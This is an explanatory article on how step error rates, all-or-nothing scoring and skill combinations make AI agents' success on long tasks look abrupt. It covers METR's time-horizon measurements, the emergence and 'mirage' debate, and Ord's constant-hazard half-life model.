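# How small step errors and skill combinations produce sudden success on long tasks

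## Long tasks, success rates and why a curve can look abrupt

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line or a web browser, to work through a task over many actions. Tests of agents, like earlier tests of plain language models, repeatedly show the same pattern. From one generation of models to the next, the chance of getting a single small part of a task right often rises smoothly, while the success rate on tasks with many such parts stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply. Several mathematical models reproduce this pattern, but they give different explanations for it and so different predictions of how soon agents will manage much longer tasks than they do now.

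### Steps and the all-or-nothing score

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tests agents on a task where they must find and fix a bug in the input files for oxDNA, a molecular dynamics package. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) lists the task as taking a skilled human nine minutes. It can be divided into five steps: run the simulation and read the error, trace the error to a file, work out which setting is wrong, correct it without changing anything else, and run the simulation again to check. An agent that identifies the wrong setting but then enters another incorrect value has completed three of the five steps, yet it fails the task just as an agent that never opened the right file does.

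A *step* is a part of a task that must go right for the task to succeed. The *step error rate*, e, is the probability that a given step goes wrong, and step accuracy is p = 1 − e. *Task success* means that every step went right, and an agent's success rate is the share of its runs that succeed. Under pass/fail scoring, each run therefore gets a single pass or fail, however many steps it contains.

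The oxDNA bug could be divided into more or fewer than five steps. Counting every command as a step might give thirty, while counting the whole diagnosis as one step might give three. More can go wrong in a larger step, so the error rate per step depends on how the task is divided and means little without the number of steps.

The next table uses invented numbers to show how scoring can make a smooth trend look abrupt. Five models attempt a task of 20 steps. Each model has ten times the training compute (the amount of calculation used to train it) of the one before and makes half as many step errors. The steps fail independently, so the chance of full success is p to the power 20, where p is the chance of getting a single step right.

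| Training compute (relative) | Average share of steps right | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.004% |
| 10 | 80% | 1.2% |
| 100 | 90% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 36% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 60% |

With partial credit, the score is the middle column, and progress looks gradual and even slows down. With all-or-nothing scoring, the two smallest models look about equally bad, although the second is about 300 times more likely to succeed than the first. On a benchmark of 100 such tasks, the first would probably have no successes and the second about one, and few people reading a chart would see that difference as progress.

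The shape of the curve also depends on the scale of the horizontal axis. On a logarithmic axis, every tenfold increase in compute takes up the same width, so the five models are evenly spaced and the success curve is flat before it rises. On a linear axis, the four smaller models crowd into the leftmost tenth of the chart. The flat stretch disappears, and the curve rises steeply at the left edge and then climbs slowly. The flat stretch is most of what makes the curve look abrupt, and in this example it is visible only if you plot compute logarithmically and score all or nothing.

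### "Emergent abilities" in 2022

The best-known term for such jumps is "emergence". Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent "if it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They inferred that nobody could predict such an ability simply by extrapolating from smaller models. Most of their evidence came from language models that answered questions after seeing a few worked examples in the prompt, and none came from agents in today's sense.

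Wei and colleagues' cases included an arithmetic test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. The score of OpenAI's GPT-3 stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then jumped at about 2 × 10²² floating-point operations (13 billion parameters). The score of Google's LaMDA jumped only at 10²³ operations (68 billion parameters). The point at which the jump occurred therefore depended on more than the task, and Wei and colleagues noted that better training data, for example, could make it occur at a smaller scale.

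Another of their cases shows that a flat line can mislead. Word in Context tests whether a model can tell which sense of a word a sentence uses. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it at any size, and its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, without the architectural changes they had proposed, later rose above chance at 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10²⁴ training operations.

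Wei and colleagues also considered whether the scoring might produce the jump. They wrote that a metric accepting only exact matches on long answers can make many small, compounding improvements look like emergence. They therefore measured cross-entropy loss on six tasks from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of over 200 benchmarks. Cross-entropy loss is a continuous score that improves whenever a model gives more probability to the correct answer, even if it still gets the answer wrong. Loss improved among small models whose ordinary scores were near chance. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that Ganguli and colleagues had already seen a similar contrast, in which overall test loss fell smoothly with scale while scores on individual tasks often jumped.

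Wei and colleagues did not think this fully explained the jumps, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, which have no long answer for one error to spoil. This objection is weaker than it looks, since a question with a one-word answer can still take several steps of reasoning that the score does not measure. It is harder to answer their other objection, that the loss curves did not explain why the ordinary scores rose suddenly or let anyone predict the scale at which they would.

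Their definition combines abruptness and unpredictability, but a change can have one property without the other. Task success looks abrupt in the invented table above, yet anyone who knew the number of steps and the trend in step accuracy could have predicted the rise. Someone who had only the pass/fail scores of the two smallest models would have had almost nothing to extrapolate from.

### How METR measures a time horizon

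Work on agents now mostly plots performance against task length instead of training compute. METR measures task length by the time a skilled human needs, and defines an agent's *time horizon* as the length of task it completes with a given probability. T50 is the time horizon at 50%, T80 at 80% and T99 at 99%.

Kwa and colleagues based the measurement on 170 tasks. Of these, 97 are software tasks from the HCAST benchmark that take people between one minute and 30 hours, and seven are machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench that take eight hours each. METR wrote the remaining 66 for this measurement. They are single-step tasks that take 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. In one eight-hour task, the agent has to write custom code for graphics processors to speed up a program that tests trading strategies, while keeping all of the program's functions.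 In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

METR then hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and times them on the tasks. They have about five years' experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean time of the successful attempts (an average taken on the logarithms, so that one very slow person counts for less). This excludes many attempts, since only 286 of the 558 human attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks in the first study succeeded. METR relies on estimates for tasks without usable timings, which include most of the longest tasks. In the enlarged suite, only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had human timings.

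Each agent then attempts each task in several separate runs, about eight in the first study and six in METR's current procedure. Software scores the runs, and METR converts every score to a pass or a fail. For tasks scored on a scale, METR sets the pass mark at human performance. For RE-Bench, this is the average score that people reach in seven to nine hours.

Finally METR fits a curve to each agent's results:

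$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log T_{50} - \log t)\big)$$

Here t is the time a human takes to complete a task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and zero into one half. When t equals T50, the bracket is zero and the predicted success rate is 50%. T80 is the task length at which the same curve crosses 80%, and Kwa and colleagues found it four to six times shorter than T50. METR does not report T99 because measuring it would require many more tasks, and very short ones, and a few broken tasks among them could swing the result.

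Of these quantities, only the human timings and the passes and failures are measurements. T50 is estimated from the fitted curve, and Fithian (*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, 2026) and others have questioned the curve's assumed shape. The first study estimated T50 at 2 seconds for GPT-2 (2019) and about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 (2025). In January 2026, METR estimated it at 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes.

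The times here are how long tasks take people, used as a measure of difficulty. A T50 of two hours does not mean that an agent can work unattended for two hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents that succeed typically finish several times faster than people, in large part because they take fewer actions. Human time also depends on who does the task. When Kwa and colleagues had people fix issues in METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. METR's figures are closer to the time a capable newcomer would need than to the time an expert who already knows the project would need.

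Human time is not a count of steps either. Converting minutes to steps requires an assumption about how many steps an hour of work contains, because METR's data do not include that number. METR also does not count repetition as length. It treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many workers could divide them up. Its model example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem. That choice favours tasks whose parts depend on one another, which is a problem for any theory that treats steps as independent.

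*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), estimates how uncertainty in human task times affects the horizons. Including this uncertainty widened the confidence intervals by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The rate of growth barely changed. A single T50 is therefore a rough figure, and comparisons between agents on the same tasks are more reliable.

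The suite is also unreliable for measurements above 16 hours, according to a notice METR added in May 2026. METR published new evaluations that November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds tasks that would take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report.

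### Survival and hazard

A curve of success against task length resembles the *survival curves* that statisticians draw for the lifetimes of patients or machine parts. For a task, a survival curve shows the share of runs that have not yet failed at each point. The *hazard* is the risk that a run that has not yet failed will fail in the next stretch of the task. The table shows 1,000 imaginary runs of a task that takes a human four hours.

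| Hour of the task (human time) | Runs intact at the start | Failures in this hour | Hazard | Surviving at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 300 | 30% | 70% |
| 2 | 700 | 140 | 20% | 56% |
| 3 | 560 | 112 | 20% | 45% |
| 4 | 448 | 112 | 25% | 34% |

Fewer runs fail in the third hour than in the second, but the hazard is the same because fewer runs remain. The fourth hour has as many failures as the third, again from fewer remaining runs, so the hazard is higher. Survival can only fall or stay level as a task goes on, but the hazard can also rise. In this example, survival drops below one half during the third hour.

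Success rates by task length compare different tasks and do not show when a run went wrong, so reading them as a survival curve means treating an eight-hour task as a four-hour task with four more hours attached. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. If the longer tasks were continuations of the shorter ones, about 24% of the runs that succeeded at the shorter length would fail before the end of the longer one. The same calculation gives about 43% for March, when the estimated success rates were 23% and 13%.

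OpenAI's own breakdown gives a reason to doubt the assumption behind these hazards. The agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. If the band of longer tasks contains more of the harder kind of work, the success rate will be lower there even if no agent becomes more likely to fail as a task goes on.

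### Three families of explanation

There are three kinds of explanation for the abrupt climb. Product models treat a long task as a chain of many steps, each with a small risk of failure. The steps' success rates multiply, so a modest cut in the step error rate produces a large gain in task success. Skill-combination models assume that a task requires several abilities together, and that success jumps when an agent has acquired enough of them, or enough connections between them, to cover the whole task. Bottleneck models attribute the jump to a single requirement so much harder than the rest that the agent completes the task more or less whenever it can meet that requirement.

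## Success as the product of many independent steps

Engineers worked out the product model long before language models existed, to explain why machines made of good parts kept failing. Høyland and Rausand (1994), in *A brief history of reliability*, recount that the first ten of Germany's V-1 missiles in the Second World War all exploded on the launching pad or came down too early, although the builders had taken great care over the parts. They describe Robert Lusser as a mathematician called in to help. According to GlobalSpec's *Reliability Engineering Handbook, Volume 1*, he worked on the V-1 test programme itself, and later for the US Army at Redstone Arsenal. Lusser saw that if a system works only when every component works, its reliability is the product of the components' reliabilities. Engineers call such components "in series", and the rule is known as Lusser's law. A missile with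 300 parts in series, each 99% reliable, would work about 5% of the time.

A long task with a pass/fail score has the same structure, with steps in place of parts.

### From step accuracy to task length

If each of n steps goes right with probability p, and no step affects another, the chance that all of them go right is

$$P(\text{success}) = p^n = (1-e)^n$$

To find how long a task can be before success falls to a chosen level s, set pⁿ equal to s and take logarithms:

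$$n_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p} \approx \frac{\ln(1/s)}{e}$$

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) derive this formula for language models in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. When e is small, ln(1 − e) is close to −e, so the formula gives a task length of about 0.69/e steps for 50% success, 0.22/e for 80% and 0.01/e for 99%.

| Step accuracy | Success on 10 steps | Success on 100 steps | Success on 1,000 steps | Steps at 50% success |
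|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | practically 0 | 14 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 |

Raising step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% takes an agent from failing most 100-step tasks to succeeding at nine in ten, and the task length it can manage half the time (its 50% length) grows tenfold. On a test of single steps, the same gain looks like a small final improvement on a nearly saturated benchmark. Sinha and colleagues make this contrast their main argument against the view that AI progress is slowing. Raising step accuracy by 0.1 percentage points adds about 0.3 steps to the 50% length when accuracy is 95%, about 8 steps at 99% and about 350 steps at 99.8%.

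All of this rests on three assumptions, which Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, sets out for the case where each step is one token, a word or piece of a word:

- Independence: whether one step goes right has no bearing on whether another does.
- Equal rates: every step has the same error rate. (Unequal rates still multiply, but no single p then describes the task.)
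- No repair: an agent that makes a mistake never goes back and corrects it.

Miranda accepts the algebra but doubts that the assumptions describe real systems, especially those that check their own output. He is criticizing Yann LeCun's well-known argument, which uses the same formula to conclude that models writing one token at a time cannot stay correct over long outputs.

The product model doesn't require full independence between steps. *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA* (2025) starts from the chain rule of probability, which says that the chance of getting every step right equals the chance of getting the first step right, times the chance of getting the second right given that the first was, and so on. This holds whether or not the steps are independent. The product model adds the assumption that these conditional chances are all the same.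 If mistakes can't be repaired, an agent's accuracy after its first mistake doesn't matter, because the run has already failed. But the formula can be wrong if step accuracy changes during runs that have had no mistakes so far.

### How sharp is the rise?

Suppose that the step error rate falls as a power of training compute C, so that e = aC⁻ᵇ, where a and b are constants. With b = 1, ten times the compute cuts errors tenfold. With b = 0.3, it halves them. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a short proof that (1 − e)ⁿ is never more than exp(−ne), and for small e the two are almost equal. Success is therefore roughly

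$$P(\text{success}) \approx \exp(-ne) = \exp(-n\,a\,C^{-b})$$

The quantity ne is the average number of errors per run, if the agent continues through all n steps even after an error. How finely to divide the task into steps is somewhat arbitrary, but the choice hardly affects ne, since twice as many steps with half the error rate give the same ne.

An agent succeeds 10% of the time when ne, the expected number of errors per run, is ln 10, or about 2.3. It succeeds 90% of the time when ne is about 0.105. Going from 10% to 90% success therefore takes about a 22-fold cut in the step error rate e, whether the task has a hundred steps or a million.

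| | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step accuracy at 10% success | 79.4% | 97.7% | 99.77% |
| Step accuracy at 90% success | 98.95% | 99.89% | 99.99% |
| Distance between them, in percentage points | 19.5 | 2.2 | 0.22 |
| Fall in the step error rate | 20-fold | 22-fold | 22-fold |

The curve for the longer task is steeper when plotted against step accuracy. On a 1,000-step task, success climbs from 10% to 90% within about a fifth of a percentage point of step accuracy. On a plot against the logarithm of compute, making the task ten times longer shifts the curve to the right by 1/b orders of magnitude (one order for b = 1, 3.3 for b = 0.3) without changing its shape. The climb from 10% to 90% covers 1.34/b orders of magnitude at either length, which is 1.3 orders (22 times the compute) for b = 1 and 4.5 orders (about 29,000 times the compute) for b = 0.3.

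So the product model alone does not produce a sudden jump on a plot of success against log compute. In the previous section's invented table, each tenfold increase in compute halved the errors (b = 0.3), and three such increases raised success only from 1.2% to 60%. For success to rise from 10% to 90% within a single tenfold increase, the product model would need b above 1.34, meaning errors would have to fall faster than compute grows. Measuring the step error rate at different levels of compute would show whether they do.

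The rise looks sudden mostly because improvements near zero are hard to see. Halving the step error rate takes the square root of the success rate, so successive halvings raise the success rate from 0.01% to 1%, 10%, 32%, 56% and 75%. The first halving hardly shows on a small benchmark, but two or three more make the agent useful.

### The "mirage" argument of 2023

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, used this reasoning against the claim that large models acquire abilities abruptly and unpredictably. They assumed that a model's cross-entropy loss per token falls as a power law in its number of parameters. The probability p of a correct token is then exp(−loss), and the probability that all L tokens of an answer are correct is p^L. When exact-match accuracy on long answers is plotted against the number of parameters on a logarithmic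 axis, it stays flat and then rises sharply, much as it does in the published cases of abrupt improvement.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on four GPT-3 models, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. After seeing two worked examples, the models had to multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers. When the answer had four or five digits, exact-match scores showed the familiar jump in performance with model size. The researchers then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the model's answer into the right one. If each digit is one token, answering 8,567 when the sum is 8,577 scores zero for exact match but is one edit away. By edit distance, performance improved smoothly with size.

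Changing the score might merely hide the jump, so their second test is stronger evidence. They kept exact match and generated more test questions. Every model, including the smallest, scored above chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as expected if every step must be correct. Accuracy had earlier appeared flat at zero partly because there were too few questions to detect rare successes.

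"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examined a wider sample of tasks from BIG-Bench. By an automatic measure of abruptness, at most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics showed any emergent abilities. In Jason Wei's hand-annotated list, exact string match and multiple-choice grade accounted for more than 92% of the claimed cases. The multiple-choice grade gives full marks if the model assigns the correct option the highest probability. For Google's LaMDA, jumps in this grade disappeared when the paper used the Brier score instead, which measures how far the probability given to the right answer falls short of one.

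Of those two metrics, only exact match has much to do with multiplied steps, because it requires many tokens to be right together. A multiple-choice grade can jump on a single token because it has a threshold, the point where the right option overtakes the best wrong one. Both metrics support the general claim about scoring, but the multiple-choice cases are not evidence for pⁿ.

Schaeffer and colleagues also produced jumps deliberately. They trained small image classifiers whose accuracy rose gradually with size, then gave credit only when a network classified every image in a set correctly. With sets of up to ten handwritten digits, an "emergent" ability appeared. The product model applies most directly here because the images in a set are separate. Its assumptions hold less well for language. Schaeffer and colleagues write in a footnote that independence is "not true", and they say the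 same in the appendix about a constant error rate per token.

### When only the whole answer counts

One objection is that exact match is often the right score. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a nearly correct fix does not get METR's oxDNA simulation running. For a user who needs the finished result, the tool goes from useless to useful, even if the edit distance was improving all along. Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists did not think the work fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

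Schaeffer and colleagues had partly conceded this. In their limitations they wrote that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences, and that they knew of no studies on whether people's judgement of quality has a threshold. They also said they had not shown that language models cannot have emergent abilities. They advised using continuous scores for forecasting and, where a strict score is used, collecting enough data to measure small success rates. Schaeffer was less guarded when he told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that "the mirage of emergent abilities only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric."

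Calling the jump a mirage is misleading for tasks judged by their real-world results, because the jump in usefulness is real. But it can still be predictable, and unpredictability was the more worrying half of the 2022 definition. Ten runs of a 20-step task at 80% step accuracy will probably contain no success, but if the agent always carries on to the end, they will also contain about 160 correct steps out of 200. That is enough to place the agent on the curve relating step accuracy to task success. The forecast depends on the accuracy of the product model, however, and someone has to score the steps.

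### Tests of the product

Researchers can test the independence assumption directly by measuring accuracy on each part of a task, multiplying the results, and comparing the product with the success rate on the whole task. They have done this several times since 2025, and the product has sometimes been too high and sometimes too low.

If each step has error rate e but errors need not be independent, the success rate on n steps can lie anywhere from 1 − ne (or zero, if that is negative) to 1 − e. It is lowest when no run has more than one error and highest when the same few runs contain all the errors. For 100 steps at 99% accuracy, the range is 0% to 99%, and the product of the step success rates is 37%. At 99.9% accuracy, the range is 90% to 99.9%, and the product is 90.5%, near the bottom. For highly reliable agents, the product can therefore be far too low if errors cluster, but dependence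 cannot make it much too high. If success falls below 1 − ne, the steps must have been harder in the chain than they were alone.

*R-HORIZON* (2025) reports several such results. Its benchmark links existing problems so that a number in each problem depends on the previous answer, and a model passes only if every answer is right. The observed figures below are the paper's measurements, and the other two columns are calculated from the average score on single problems.

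| Model and problem set | One problem | Problems in the chain | Product | Lowest value at an unchanged error rate | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B, MATH500 | 93.6% | 8 | 58.9% | 48.8% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME25 | 87.3% | 5 | 50.7% | 36.5% | 24.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, AIME25 | 92.3% | 5 | 67.0% | 61.5% | 29.2% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, AIME24 | 93.7% | 5 | 72.2% | 68.5% | 69.2% |

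AIME24 and AIME25 are the 2024 and 2025 editions of an American mathematics competition. In the last row, the model's AIME24 result is close to the product, but the same model did less than half as well on AIME25 as the product predicts. The models fairly rarely made mistakes in the links between problems. More often they got the problems themselves wrong, and they frequently stopped after answering only some of them.

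A training experiment in *R-HORIZON* provides even stronger evidence against the idea that step accuracy determines task success. Further training on single problems raised R1-Qwen-7B's single-problem score from 93.6% to 95.6%, but its score on chains of eight fell from 11.8% to 8.4%. Training on chains of four produced a slightly lower single-problem score, 94.6%, but an eight-problem score of 50.6%, which is six times as high and much closer to the 64% expected if success on each problem were independent.

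Sinha and colleagues found a similar shortfall on a much simpler task. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a whole number to each of a list of common words. On each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. A model with a constant 99% accuracy per turn would have an even chance of reaching turn 69 without an error, but the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. That corresponds to an average step accuracy of about 95.5%. The first turn is a poor guide partly because the total starts at zero, so the model doesn't yet have to do any real addition. The models were also nearly perfect at looking up numbers and at adding two numbers when these were separate tasks. Their accuracy fell because they had to keep track of the total while doing both, which testing each part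 separately would not have shown.

There is also evidence that equal error rates can be a fair assumption. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) used a random sample of moves to estimate how often language models get a single move wrong in a disk-moving puzzle, and the error rate changed very little as the number of disks grew. This is good evidence that individual moves do not get harder in larger puzzles, but it does not show how a single agent would perform with a long history of its own moves in view. Even if the rates are equal, the product model requires an error rate below one in a million for an even chance of a million correct moves in a row.

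In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) found the opposite error, with the product underestimating success. They ran 19 models on single software tickets and on chains of up to 20 linked tickets, such as renewing an expired login and then fetching a sensor reading. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of single tickets, which predicts a pass rate of about 35% on 20-ticket chains if the steps are independent, but it passed 72.7% of them. Across all the models, the product was 41.4% and the observed rate was 74.4%, excluding two groups of chains with many cases that no model solved. That observed rate is roughly what the product would be for seven tickets instead of twenty.

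That may be close to literally true. The grader checks only the last ticket and the earlier ones that the outcome depends on, and successful runs on 20-ticket chains typically needed 14 tool calls, fewer than one per ticket. Many of the 20 tickets were therefore not steps as defined here. Wan and colleagues give this as one cause of the gap. They also suggest that a model that handles the early tickets in a simulated company's software tends to handle the later ones too, so failures cluster in the same runs. Unlike the first cause, this would violate independence. Their comparison does not separate the two causes. Separating them would require chains in which every ticket has to be right and the grader checks them all.

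## Agents with a half-life: a constant risk of failure per unit of task length

Predicting METR's results from the product model requires the number of steps in each task, but METR records only how long each task takes a person. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord avoided the need for a step count by assuming that an agent has a fixed risk of failing for each minute a human would need for the task. This risk alone, the agent's hazard, determines its success rate at every task length.

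### Exponential decay

Write λ for the hazard per human minute. The chance that the agent completes a task that takes a person t minutes is

$$P(\text{success}) = e^{-\lambda t} = 2^{-t/T_{50}}, \qquad T_{50} = \frac{\ln 2}{\lambda}$$

Radioactive decay follows the same formula, with T50 as the half-life. The best agent in METR's data when Ord wrote, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a T50 of 59 minutes. With a constant hazard, that means a failure risk of about 1.2% for each minute a human would need for the task, regardless of how long the agent itself takes. Its success rate would be 50% on one-hour tasks, 25% on two-hour tasks and 12.5% on three-hour tasks.

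A constant hazard also means that past success has no effect on future risk. An agent that has worked for three hours, measured in human time, without a fatal mistake has the same 50% chance of surviving the next 59 minutes as it had at the start. Exponential decay is the only survival curve with this property, and Ord remarks that it would be surprising to find it in agents that reason. One might expect the risk to fall as an agent learns its way around a task, or to rise as its context fills up.

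### Why the division into steps doesn't matter

In the product model, an error rate means little until someone says how large a step is. A hazard per human minute avoids the problem. Take an agent with a half-life of 60 minutes and divide a 60-minute task in the three ways that Ord suggests:

| Division of the task | Success on each part | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| One 60-minute task | 50% | 50% |
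| Six 10-minute parts | 89.1% | 0.891⁶ = 50% |
| One 20-minute part and forty 1-minute parts | 79.4% and 98.85% | 0.794 × 0.9885⁴⁰ = 50% |

Splitting a task into parts doesn't change the chance of completing it, because multiplying exponentials adds their exponents. For parts lasting *a* and *b* minutes, the chance of completing both is e^(−λa) × e^(−λb) = e^(−λ(a+b)), which depends only on their total length.

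The steps therefore no longer have to be equal, as they do in the product model, but their risks have to match their lengths. This assumes that a part that takes a person ten minutes is nearly ten times as likely to go wrong as a part that takes one minute, whether the work is debugging or filling in a form. Ord gives examples where this fails. AI systems can't solve some simple spatial puzzles that people solve in seconds, while rote mathematics can take a person a very long time and a machine almost none. At best the rule holds on average over a varied set of tasks, and Ord claimed only that something like it seemed "roughly true or stochastically true".

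### Monday and Tuesday

Ord uses the model to answer a puzzle about time horizons. If an agent can do an eight-hour task, why can't it do a 16-hour task by doing two eight-hour tasks in a row?

Suppose the agent has a 50% chance of getting Monday's work right and, if it does, the same chance of getting Tuesday's work right. It completes the two-day task only 25% of the time because both days must go right in the same run. To complete the task half the time, it would need a 71% success rate on each day. Similarly, an agent that completes one day's work 80% of the time completes two days' work 64% of the time.

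The calculation assumes that nobody checks the work on Monday evening and has the agent redo it if necessary, though anyone who employed such an agent probably would.

Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. A rate of 90% falls to 81%, while a rate of 10% falls to 1%, so the reliable agent loses a tenth of its successes and the unreliable one loses nine tenths.

### Fixed ratios between time horizons

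The product model's formula for task length carries over, with the hazard in place of the step error rate: the time horizon for a success rate of p is ln(1/p)/λ. Dividing the horizon for one success rate, p, by the horizon for another, q, cancels the hazard:

$$\frac{T_p}{T_q} = \frac{\ln p}{\ln q}$$

T80 is therefore ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32 times T50, whether the agent is weak or strong. As a check, three stretches of work with an 80% success rate each have a combined success rate of 0.8³ = 0.512, or about 50%.

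| Time horizon | Share of T50 | If T50 is 59 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| T80 | 0.32 (about 1/3) | 19 minutes |
| T90 | 0.15 (about 1/7) | 9 minutes |
| T99 | 0.0145 (about 1/70) | 51 seconds |
| T99.9 | 0.00144 (about 1/700) | 5 seconds |

All lengths in the last column are calculated from the model. Beyond 99%, each extra nine of required reliability makes the horizon ten times shorter.

Ord also converted the ratios into waiting times. Kwa and colleagues had estimated that T50 doubled about every seven months. At that pace, T80 would reach any given length about one year after T50, and T99 about four years after T50. Each further nine of reliability (99.9%, then 99.99%) would take roughly two more years. A faster trend would shorten all these delays in proportion.

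### How well the curve fits

METR's paper has a chart for each of six agents. Bars show the agent's success rate on tasks of different lengths, and a log-logistic curve runs through them. Ord drew an exponential curve over each chart and compared the two curves by eye. The exponential fitted some agents better and others worse, and he judged it about as good overall.

The S shape of Kwa and colleagues' curves is compatible with exponential decay, because an exponential curve also looks S-shaped when task length is plotted on a logarithmic axis, as it is in their charts. The logarithmic axis stretches out the range of very short tasks, on which the agent almost always succeeds, into a flat section at the left.

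The exponential and log-logistic curves fit about equally well. Ord preferred the exponential because it is the simplest survival curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. That preference is reasonable if the fits really are equal, but the two curves are hard to tell apart over much of the range. The next table shows both curves for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The exponential uses only the model's T50 of 59 minutes, while the log-logistic also uses its T80, which METR put at around 15 minutes.

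| Human task time | Success with a constant hazard | Success on the log-logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98.8% | 98.4% |
| 15 minutes | 84% | 80% |
| 59 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 24% | 33% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 11% |

For tasks shorter than an hour, the two curves stay within about four percentage points of each other. At eight hours they differ by a factor of 30. Kwa and colleagues report an average success rate of 4% for this agent on the eight-hour RE-Bench tasks, which is between the two curves. With seven tasks and about eight runs of each, that is about two successes, far too few to tell which curve fits better.

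Neither curve reproduces the jump in success rates that Kwa and colleagues point out between tasks under a minute and tasks over a minute. The kind of work also changes at that point, from single-step questions to tasks that need an agent.

Ord checked the model against the ratio of T80 to T50. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model predicts a T80 of 19 minutes and a ratio of 0.32, while METR's estimate of 15 minutes gives a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough given how noisy the estimates are, and for a single agent it is. But across agents, METR's T80 estimates were four to six times shorter than T50, where a constant hazard implies about three times, so the model consistently predicts too long a T80. This is weaker evidence against the model than it sounds, because all the agents attempted the same tasks and a few unusual tasks could shift every ratio together. METR also reads both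 horizons off its fitted log-logistic curve, so the check compares one curve with another and tests the model against the passes and failures only indirectly.

### The human curve

People's success rates fall more slowly with task length than a constant hazard predicts. The professionals METR hired succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, their success rate would be 25% at three hours, 6.25% at six and about 0.4% at twelve, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time at twelve hours.

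Ord suggests that people may be better than agents at going back to correct parts of a task that went wrong. If so, he writes, current AI has a notable inefficiency. He also offers a more mundane explanation, which is that the human curve combines people of different ability. Even if each person had a constant hazard, the combined curve would fall more slowly than an exponential, because the most able people would account for a larger share of the successes on longer tasks.

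Kwa and colleagues think the human time horizon they measured, 1.5 hours, is artificially low. They had expected around eight hours, since they paid people to spend up to that long on a task. But the pay scheme encouraged people to guess quickly or give up early and move on to a task where they could expect to earn more. Others lacked the expertise for their task. Someone who doesn't know the field can fail a short task as easily as a long one, and such failures would flatten the curve even without error correction.

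### Limits of the evidence

Ord called the results "merely suggestive". All of his data came from METR's tasks, which can be scored automatically, involve no other agents and seldom require careful use of a limited resource. He said it was unknown whether the pattern would hold for other kinds of tasks.

In *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, Holmes and Schmitt (2026) fitted the same one-parameter curve to AI attempts at 50 problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by programming. They measured length by the times of the five fastest human solvers. With the problems grouped, the median R² (the share of variation that the curve accounts for) was 0.92 across 22 model configurations, which they describe as moderate support. Grouping averages out differences between problems, so the fit to single problems would be looser.

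*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) measured length in steps on artificial tasks, such as applying a series of edits. It used a statistic that penalises extra parameters to compare three descriptions of how success falls with length: a constant risk per step, a straight-line decline, and a threshold beyond which success collapses. Constant risk fit best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. A threshold fit best in the other eight, with strong models staying close to perfect up to a critical length. The paper did not test a risk per step that gradually falls, so its results are not evidence against one.

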